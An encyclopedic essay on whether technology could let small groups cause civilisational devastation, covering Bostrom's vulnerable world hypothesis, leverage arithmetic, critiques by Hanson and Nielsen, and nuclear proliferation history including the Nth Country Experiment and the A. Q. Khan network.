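# Small groups, concentrated power and the spread of destructive technology as an existential risk

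## What it means for technology to spread destructive power

Researchers who study global catastrophic risks, events that could harm much of humanity or end it, are concerned that scientific progress reduces the number of people and the amount of money and skill needed to do enormous harm. For most of history, a person who wanted to kill thousands needed an army, which had to be paid, fed and kept obedient. Some weapons have already reduced the need for an army, and a number of scientists and philosophers think future ones could remove it.

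Technology can disperse power by enabling more people to do great harm, as a cheap way of making a lethal pathogen would. It can also concentrate power by reducing the number of people a ruler needs in order to rule. Large-scale automated policing would do this by replacing officers who might refuse orders.

Technology can both spread destructive power and concentrate power by doing the work of helpers whom attackers and dictators would otherwise need. Helpers can refuse, desert, inform the authorities or make mistakes, so replacing them removes a check. If the means of mass killing spread widely enough, someone who has them will probably be willing to use them, whereas extreme concentration of power leaves nobody able to stop the few who hold it. Measures against the spread of weapons may also concentrate power, since a government that watched everyone closely enough to catch a lone attacker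 would gain a good deal of power over everyone else.

A weapon's destructive power is separate from the number of people who can get it. Nuclear weapons multiplied destructive power but barely spread it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* put the Cold War peak at 70,000 warheads. Yet only nine states had nuclear weapons when he wrote, and as far as anyone knew, no group outside a state had ever owned one.

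### Leverage, diffusion and small malign groups

Leverage is the harm or control that one person or small group can achieve relative to its size. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to others as barriers of cost, skill or material fall. Either can rise without the other. The hydrogen bomb gave a few heads of government extraordinary leverage but diffused very little, while rifles have diffused almost everywhere and give each owner only modest leverage. The literature on small groups is mostly about capabilities that give very high leverage and also diffuse.

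A small malign group is an individual or small organisation willing to cause mass harm. It could be a terrorist cell, a few army officers, or a few employees of a company that runs a dangerous system. The definition requires willingness, so it excludes accidents, although a careless laboratory could accidentally release the same pathogen that a malign group would release deliberately.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how to measure leverage. Nineteen hijackers killed 2,977 people, about 157 each. This figure is too high in one respect, because it ignores the people who financed, planned and directed the operation. The hijackers also relied heavily on what others had built, flying fuelled airliners into occupied buildings instead of making a large weapon of their own.

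Suppose that one person released a pathogen once and that its toll matched that of COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) measures the pandemic's toll by excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number that earlier trends would predict. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023. The attacker's leverage would be 22.1 million, about 141,000 times that of a September 11 hijacker. If nineteen people had worked together on the release, each would account for about 1.16 million deaths, still about 7,400 times as many as each hijacker.

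The comparison uses only the pandemic's death toll, so it does not depend on how COVID-19 began. The toll is uncertain. Excess deaths include people who died because health services were disrupted, and official reports attribute only 7.0 million deaths to the disease. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020* (2022) gave an earlier estimate that covered two years instead of four, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Even with the 7.0 million figure, the lone attacker's leverage would be around 45,000 times the hijackers'.

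The chance of success matters far more than the choice of estimate. The 157 records something that happened, whereas the 22.1 million assumes that the release works. Suppose that an attempt had one chance in a thousand of reaching that toll and otherwise killed nobody. The expected number of deaths would be

22,100,000 × 0.001 = 22,100,

which is still about 140 times the hijackers' figure. The two come out equal when the chance of success is about one in 141,000. (This is generous to the hijackers, whose own plan could have failed.) Nobody knows the real chance for a pathogen, and it surely varies a great deal with the skill of the people trying.

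### Joy, Rees and Nielsen

The worry about small groups reached a wide public in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) contrasted the weapons of the 20th century with three technologies that he expected to matter most in the 21st: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Building a nuclear weapon had taken rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. Joy thought that people could use the newer technologies with knowledge alone, without large facilities or scarce materials, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

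He was especially worried about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an organism or a tiny machine that copies itself can go on doing damage after its maker has stopped. Copying is also why a pathogen could have so much more leverage than a hijacked aircraft. The attacker has to cause only the first infections, and the people who catch the disease pass it on.

Joy's essay also discusses concentrated power. Joy had been troubled by a passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which turned out to be the work of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Kaczynski argued that if humans kept control of intelligent machines, a tiny elite would control them. Better techniques would give this elite more control over everyone else, and it would no longer need the mass of people because it would no longer need their work. Joy considered Kaczynski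 criminally insane, and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of his, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. He also used Kaczynski as an example of a lone attacker, remarking that it was lucky he had trained as a mathematician and not as a molecular biologist.

Some of Joy's forecasts have not come true. He thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers" was quite likely within 20 years, but by 2020 nobody had built one of these machines, which would make almost anything molecule by molecule. His argument about biology assumed much less technical progress, and later writers have mostly kept that part.

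Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a similar case in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* (published in the US as *Our Final Hour*). In the prologue, he wrote that individuals or small groups with advanced technology would come to overshadow the nuclear threat. He imagined ordinary citizens with the destructive capacity that had belonged to the leaders of nuclear states. If millions of people had that capacity, he argued, one irrational act or mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Rees gave error almost as much attention as malice, so his subject is wider than small malign groups. He also doubted that this extreme case would ever arise, comparing it to a house of cards too tall for anyone to build.

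In the nearer term, he forecast that some individuals would be able, perhaps within a decade, to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks without the support of a network. *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article published shortly before the book, put the number of such people in the millions and gave no date. Both forecasts are hard to check, because people can have this power and never use it.

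In 2017 Rees later bet the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. COVID-19 was the only event in that period on the right scale, so the outcome depended on whether the pandemic had started with a laboratory accident. A few weeks before the bet was due to be settled, the science writer Matt Ridley (2024) expected Rees to pay but thought this would be the wrong result. By then Rees had put more weight on biology. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) explained that it is hard to make a hydrogen bomb in secret, but millions of people will one day be able to misuse biotechnology much as they can already misuse computers.

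The physicist Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) starts from a graph with two curves, one for the good that an ordinary person or small group can do and one for the harm. Both rise as science advances. The harm is currently limited. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, roughly half as many as the September 11 attacks killed per attacker, but he did not endanger humanity. Nielsen asks whether an ordinary person or small group will one day be able to do so. He uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, inexpensive method that a few people with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today, but expects that someone will eventually discover one and that artificial intelligence far beyond human ability would make this happen sooner.

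Leverage depends on the target as well as the weapon. Nielsen points out that a method can be a recipe for ruin in one setting and harmless in another. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little in one with immunity, and a missile is less of a threat to a country with a working shield.

He also raises the main objection to his own graph, which is that violence between individuals fell over the past four centuries, while science was doing most to increase individual power. Perhaps cooperation, shared norms and better institutions have grown at least as fast as the means of doing harm, so a person's effective ability to hurt others has hardly changed. The decline in violence is good evidence about typical people but much weaker evidence about recipes for ruin, since one person using such a recipe would be enough to cause disaster.

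Nielsen acknowledges that his positive case is also thin. He offers no detailed argument that recipes for ruin exist to be found, and says that belief in them seems to depend on a person's training. In his experience, physicists and chemists have a sense of how much may be undiscovered in the physical world, and most economists do not. An intuition that varies so much by profession cannot settle the matter, though it may explain why the two sides so often misunderstand each other.

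Nielsen argues that the power an advanced AI system confers matters more than who or what controls it. A perfectly obedient system could do immense damage if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult. On this view, dispersal and concentration are both ways for great power to end up in bad hands.

### Mass casualties, civilisational devastation and existential catastrophe

Writers on this subject often move between three outcomes of very different size. "Mass casualties" has no agreed threshold. Rees and Pinker set it at a million for their bet, but people commonly use the phrase for attacks that kill a few thousand. Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's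 potential.

| Event or threshold | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks | 2,977 | 0.00005% |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 (WHO, excess deaths) | 22.1 million | 0.3% |
| Civilisational devastation (Bostrom, by deaths) | about 1.2 billion | 15% |
| Human extinction | everyone | 100% |

A lone attacker who killed as many people as COVID-19 would have far more leverage than any terrorist in history, but would still have to kill more than fifty times as many to reach Bostrom's threshold.

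Grey and Segerie (2025) use different thresholds. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of the dangers from AI, they call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of people over a wide area and humanity can eventually recover. One of their historical examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or roughly 3 to 6 percent of the people then alive. The example fits only if "affected" covers the sick as well as the dead.

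Rees's book shows how easily people confuse the collapse of civilisation with human extinction. He put the odds at no better than fifty-fifty that "our present civilisation on Earth" would survive the century, and people have often retold this as an even chance of extinction. In 2014 Rees said he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out, but had thought it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. The prologue invites the misreading, since a few lines after giving the odds he describes a universe filled with "nothing but base matter". Joy similarly set the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of extinction beside Kurzweil's "better than even chance of making it through", as though both were estimates of the same thing.

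Bostrom chose his lower bar because he wanted to know what would justify drastic measures, such as far more surveillance, and he thought a disaster well short of extinction would. He kept a separate version of his hypothesis for existential catastrophe. Evidence that a few people could kill a million others does not by itself support either version.

An existential catastrophe also need not involve mass death. Grey and Segerie include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. This is an extreme case of lock-in, in which a political order is so secure that nobody can correct or remove it for a very long time. To do existential harm, a small group of attackers would have to kill nearly everyone or cause a collapse with no recovery. A ruling group could do it with far fewer deaths if its rule never ended. Grey and Segerie place the concentration of power among "systemic" risks, which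 they describe as effects that no single actor intended. That description suits a gradual drift of wealth and influence towards a few companies but fits poorly with a group that sets out to seize a country.

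## The argument that one invention could let a few people destroy civilisation

The most developed argument that a small group could devastate civilisation is the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom set out in 2019. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot un-invent things, so if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

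Bostrom illustrates a black ball with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", which changes one fact about physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear scientist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In the thought experiment, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough.

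Szilard has no good options in this world. He cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, which would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the students and staff it expelled would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would find the method independently. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some and fragments would lie everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, live without electricity or glass, and face constant surveillance and on-the-spot execution for owning the wrong materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build more of them.

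### The premises

Bostrom's formal statement is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". A world in that condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
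- Limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. These few are the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom sets a high threshold for devastation. He notes that 15 percent of the world's population is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. On his economic measure, world GDP would have to fall by more than half, whereas it fell by 15 percent or less in the Great Depression.

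The version that concerns small groups is the Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilisational devastation extremely likely. In a Type-2 vulnerability, the devastation is caused by actors with ordinary motives, either powerful states with a strong incentive to strike first or very many people who each do a little harm that adds up. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and its users cause the devastation by accident.

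The Type-1 argument has five steps:

1. Scientific and technological development continues.
2. One of the things that people could discover is an easy way to cause enormous destruction.
3. After someone discovers it, neither secrecy nor control of materials stops it from spreading.
4. Some of the people who can use it want to, whatever happens to them.
5. The police cannot stop nearly all of them.

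If step 2 is true, "Easy nukes" supports steps 3 to 5 well. It gives little support to step 2, beyond showing that nuclear weapons are hard to make because of physical facts that nobody chose and that could have been different.

### Ease, destructiveness and 8,000 people

Whether a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. He thinks this might fall short of a civilisational vulnerability, because the great majority of cities would probably escape destruction. Even so, a well-resourced organisation such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that could kill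 billions after one release. He counts this as a civilisational vulnerability and thinks some group would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

The difference is large in numbers. By deaths, the threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion people. If each small nuclear device killed 100,000, which is generous for a few kilotons, attackers would need 12,000 successful detonations. With the biological agent they would need one. (Fewer bombs might be enough to bring about the lasting fall in world GDP.)

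A person who could make a hydrogen bomb at home would not be able to destroy civilisation alone, since carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without being caught would still be very hard. Bostrom thinks "easy nukes" is a vulnerability anyway, because hundreds of people would each destroy a city without any need to coordinate. For any act, however cruel or self-defeating, he expects some small fraction of people to choose it, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or a wish to see what happens. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of about 8 billion people, one in a million is

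8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000 people.

That fraction is a guess, and it counts people who are willing to attack, whether or not they are able to. If one person in a thousand could use the technology, and ability were unrelated to willingness, eight people would be both willing and able. Eight people with one hydrogen bomb each could not devastate the world, but eight with the biological agent would be more than enough to do so.

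The need to work in teams reduces the danger further. Five people picked at random would all belong to the residual about once in 10³⁰ tries, so members would have to seek each other out, and every approach to a stranger would risk exposure. Even if all 8,000 found partners, they would form only 1,600 teams of five.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put a similar argument into a formula. Let E be the number of actors who control a means of ending civilisation and P each actor's chance of using it in a given year. If they act independently and the first use always works, civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(E×y), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. Sotos's stand-in for E was the number of scientists with at least five publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000.

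With that E, a yearly chance per scientist (P) of one in a million gives a median survival time of about four years, while one in 100 million gives about 390 years. Sotos's forecast of "decades to centuries" depends heavily on P, which nobody has measured. Those scientists have no method of ending civilisation to misuse today. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. The model is best read as an account of what would follow if step 2 were true.

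### Why halving the number of willing attackers might barely help

Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who want to cause this kind of destruction, would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet. It could take one, a hundred or many thousands, and he suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely.

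He does not show the calculation, but it is short. Let R be the size of the residual and N the number of attackers it would take. Devastation follows if R is at least as large as N. If N is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, from 1 up to some number larger than R, the risk is proportional to the logarithm of R. Halving R subtracts the logarithm of 2, which is about 0.30 in base 10, so the risk falls by a fraction of

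0.30 ÷ log₁₀ R.

For R = 8,000 the logarithm is 3.90, so halving R cuts the risk by 7.7 percent. The cut is 10 percent for a residual of 1,000 people and 5 percent for a million, which matches the range Bostrom gives. Going from 8,000 willing people to 4,000 saves the world only if the technology needs more than 4,000 attackers and no more than 8,000.

Bostrom also states the assumption in terms of deaths. If a technology let an average person easily kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Each figure determines how many attackers it would take to kill 1.2 billion people.

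| Deaths each attacker can cause | Attackers needed for 1.2 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

If all 8,000 people attacked and succeeded, and no two of them killed the same victims, they would pass the threshold in every row. Even 4,000 would pass it, so halving the residual would achieve nothing. Governments would have to cut it by 85 percent to stay below the threshold even in the mildest case. The gain of 5 to 10 percent appears only if the range also includes less lethal technologies, or if far fewer than 8,000 people could act.

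The statistician Harold Jeffreys argued for spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude when the scale of a quantity is unknown, because this is the only assignment unaffected by multiplying the scale by a constant. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) notes that many people are suspicious of it because it conflicts with the standard axioms of probability. Over all positive numbers, the total probability is infinite instead of 1. Bostrom avoids this problem by using a finite range, but the answer then depends on where the range begins and ends, as the table illustrates.

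Terrorist attacks become much rarer as their death tolls rise. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) covers 13,274 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2008. Among those with at least ten deaths, the tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.2, so each tenfold band of severity contains about one twenty-fifth as many attacks as the band below it. An even spread would put the same number in each band. If the lethality of future technologies followed the same curve, halving the residual would cut the risk by about 62 percent (1 − 0.5^1.4). The risk would also be very small to begin with, because extremely lethal technologies would be so rare.

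Past attacks are a poor guide to this, though, because they reflect what people did with existing weapons, often without trying to kill as many as possible. The deadliest killed about 3,000. The curve does not fit even small attacks well. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) found that a power law with this exponent, starting from one death, predicts that 4.0 percent of fatal attacks would kill at least ten people, while the actual share was 7.5 percent.

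A bigger weakness in the halving argument is that it treats success as all or nothing. Suppose instead that each of 8,000 attackers had a one in 100,000 chance of devastating civilisation. The total risk would be 7.7 percent, and halving the number of attackers would almost halve it, to 3.9 percent. If each had a one in 1,000 chance, the total would be 99.97 percent, and halving the number of attackers would only reduce it to 98.2 percent. Having fewer willing attackers therefore helps a great deal only when the technology is hard to use.

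The original result holds again if the chance of success is unknown. If that chance is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between one in 100 million and certainty, halving the number of attackers cuts the risk from about 52 percent to 48 percent, a relative reduction of about 7 percent. Bostrom's figure reasonably expresses near-total ignorance about a future technology, but it should not be applied to a particular technology about which people know something.

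He makes a related exception for new dangerous methods, which perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory can use at first. Screening the people who work there could make a real difference for a few years. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and that governments could shrink it by opposing totalitarian movements, which he thinks radicalise many of its members. That would be valuable against a technology that only a few people could master. But Bostrom and van der Merwe conclude in *How vulnerable is the world?* that the residual would have to disappear almost entirely if anybody could use the technology, since in many cases one person would be enough.

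### An open question that is hard to close

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Critics often read him as claiming more. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats him as an advocate of worldwide surveillance. Several commenters objected that he only describes what would be necessary if a certain kind of technology existed. The essay's author pointed to the policy summary at the top of Bostrom's paper, which says that a general defence against such inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone.

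Bostrom does not argue that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He writes that the case for stronger policing and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he never gives a probability. A reader who puts it at 1 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent can both accept the whole paper and disagree about what to do. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) counts the refusal to argue for the hypothesis as a strength, because a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. Nielsen proposes a rival, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum.

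The hypothesis is also very hard to refute. It has no deadline, so a black ball could still appear after any number of harmless inventions. The definition of a black ball makes refutation harder still, as an exchange about *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* shows. The essay's author suggested that good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance. A commenter replied that if masks could save us, the pathogen would not devastate civilisation by default, so it would not be a black ball. That is correct, but it means that a successful defence only shows that one technology was not a black ball and never counts against the hypothesis. The essay's author eventually conceded that he could not disprove the belief that some technology is incompatible with civilisation in every context.

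One objection is that the Earth is so old that any trivially easy way to cause a planetary disaster would have occurred by chance long ago. Nielsen answers that chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand physics or chemistry can search deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain covered by a thin protective coat. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect that a hot enough spark could set the whole surface alight until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. The example shows that people can live in a vulnerable world without knowing it, but it gives no reason to think that we do.

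Ćirković considers the urn a very crude model of invention. Engineers develop, test and improve new technologies in steps that build on older ones, so he thinks researchers could map the possibilities in advance, find the black balls and avoid drawing them. Bostrom partly agrees, and suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands join some of them, so that drawing one pulls others along. One difficulty with the map is that experts can be badly wrong about what is possible. Speaking as an expert in explosives, Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. The map would also help people who want to cause harm, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can increase them by spreading dangerous information.

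### Hanson's doubt about the trend

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that the hypothesis is worth discussing but doubts that the world is moving towards it. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that many people in the technology industry think small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. He says he has not yet seen a data series that shows such a trend for any of them.

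Hanson quotes two people who looked for a trend in how much damage small groups can do. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill alone, and they said several hundred. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, first published in 2012, he claims that this number has not risen in 2,000 years, because a person could always use fire or poison or sink a ship. Larger weapons need larger teams, which meet more resistance. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or roughly one to three deaths per employee. Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. It rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and he found no strong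 trend in the damage that small actors can do.

The terrorism data suggest the same thing. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* found that the distribution of death tolls was largely stable over 40 years, despite great political changes. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) found that the largest attacks fit the same distribution as the small ones, so they do not look like the first signs of a new kind of violence. The security expert Bruce Schneier, by contrast, argues in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (Schneier on Security, 2017) that guns, explosives and malware all become more harmful as technology improves, so a single attacker can do more damage. But Hanson wants to see the toll per attacker measured, and more harmful weapons do not by themselves show that it is rising.

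Hanson has the stronger argument about the trend, because the record shows no sign of a steady rise in what lone attackers and small groups achieve. How much this counts against Bostrom depends on whether a black ball would follow a trend or come as a surprise. "Easy nukes" would be a surprise, and a chart of the power of explosives up to 1938 would not have predicted a weapon that could destroy a city.

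Kelly's ratio for the Manhattan Project has a related problem, since it assigns the whole cost of the invention to the first two bombs. Nielsen puts the project's cost at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, and cites an estimate that a later, far more powerful type of bomb cost $4.9 million each in 1996 dollars, including development. Small groups still could not get nuclear weapons at the lower cost, because the materials remained scarce and guarded.

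Hanson also worries that reasoning from very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes may lead to bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. It is difficult to weigh an extreme scenario that favours more government against an equally extreme one that favours less, and he thinks Bostrom should have looked for unfamiliar dangers of strong government as well as unfamiliar benefits. Bostrom says he wrote almost nothing about the downsides because they are already well known. He does mention the risk of lock-in, in which a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

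## Why some weapons spread and others stayed with states

One step in Bostrom's argument is that neither secrecy nor control of materials stops a dangerous technology from spreading after someone discovers it. The historical record is mixed. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and Russian revolutionaries used it to kill the tsar 14 years later. But only nine governments have the atomic bomb, more than 80 years after it was first built.

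Five factors explain most of the difference. A technology spreads more easily if it needs no scarce materials, if using it takes little skill, if ordinary customers want to buy it, if others can copy it, and if governments do little to control it. The table compares five technologies on these factors. The last, EternalBlue, is software that US intelligence wrote to break into computers. It leaked in 2017.

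| Technology | Scarce materials | Skill needed | Commercial demand | Ease of copying | Efforts at control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Very high, in large teams | None for the weapon, some for reactors | Hard | Treaties, inspections, sanctions, air strikes |
| Dynamite | No | Low | Very high | Easy | Patents, later national laws |
| Kalashnikov rifle | No | Low | Low at first, since governments bought it | Easy for a state with factories | Secrecy until the 1950s, then free export |
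| Small drones | No | Low to moderate | High | Easy | Weak |
| EternalBlue | No | High to write, modest to reuse | None | Almost free | Secrecy, then a software fix |

### Three physicists design a bomb

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists to design one using only published sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts had begun to worry that an unknown number of other countries would follow. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute, has published the records that the US government has released about the project.

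Livermore started with two men who had just finished their doctorates and added another in 1965. None had worked on weapons. They could use unclassified technical help and the laboratory's computers, and their supervisors communicated with them only in writing to avoid giving anything away by their reactions. By the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had finished a bomb design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

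The result is strong evidence that secrecy about the design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s, but weaker evidence that any small group could build a bomb. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project.

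The three people in the experiment did not build anything, so it did not test whether they could have turned a good design into a weapon. Engineers and craftsmen have tacit knowledge, the practical skill that they learn by doing and from each other and that written instructions do not convey. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would pass on only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to transfer.

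The largest obstacle was producing the material. The project's report estimated that a plant to do this would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, at the prices of the time, and would need several hundred staff. Running it for one year would have taken around a hundred times as much labour as designing the bomb. Although a small group could manage the design, only a government or a very large company could build and run the plant.

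A group that stole or bought the material would avoid most of that work. Robert Selden, one of the designers, later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. After the September 11 attacks, he said that a terrorist group could certainly make a nuclear weapon if it was technically very capable and had a lot of resources.

### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan came closer than anyone else to selling the expensive part of making a nuclear bomb, the means to enrich uranium. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) traces how he did it. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. The same kind of centrifuge can turn natural uranium into fuel for power stations and, with further enrichment, into material for bombs.

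Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him because they wanted to keep watching him. Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978.

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence services apparently missed that he had gone from importing to exporting. His network supplied Iran and Libya, and probably North Korea. An Iraqi memo suggests that he also offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990. The Iraqis seem to have turned him down because they suspected a sting.

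Libya was Khan's most ambitious customer and reportedly paid him more than $100 million. It received its first 20 centrifuges in 1997, and in 2000 it ordered components for 10,000 of a more advanced model. Each had around 100 parts, so the order came to about a million. A Malaysian engineering company made some of them and later said it had believed they were for Dubai's oil and gas industry. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya, and two months later Libya renounced its weapons programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf soon pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

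The network, which covered three continents, shows how porous export controls were. A summary published by the Rising Powers Initiative, of a dossier on the network by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, raises the possibility that terrorist groups as well as states could buy nuclear technology off the shelf. *The nuclear black market*, an article from the same period by RUSI, another British think tank, reported no evidence yet of terrorist groups benefiting, although there had been attempts in the 1990s to acquire expertise and materials.

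Libya's experience suggests why nuclear weapons stayed with states. Libya had oil money, its own territory and a seller, A. Q. Khan, who was willing to supply almost everything, including blueprints for a weapon, but after six years it still had no bomb. A terrorist group would have needed somewhere to install and run thousands of centrifuges without anyone noticing, so most of what Khan sold would have been useless to it.

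Khan is a better example of a small group gaining leverage than any of his customers. A few people, working from inside a state laboratory, spread the means of making bomb material to at least two other countries. The Pakistani government has always said that he acted alone. Laufer is more doubtful, because military officers from the laboratory travelled with Khan to North Korea.

### Kennedy's forecast

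In the early 1960s many experts expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they have. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 nuclear-armed nations. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

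Kennedy's figures were a warning meant to change what people did, so it is a little unfair that people often cite them as a failed prediction. He said that there might be so many nuclear powers "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, in reply to a reporter who asked whether he still had any hope of one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August.

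The predictions in the secret study behind his remarks are easier to check. In his Asterisk essay *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, lists the eight states that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China and Israel did so by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

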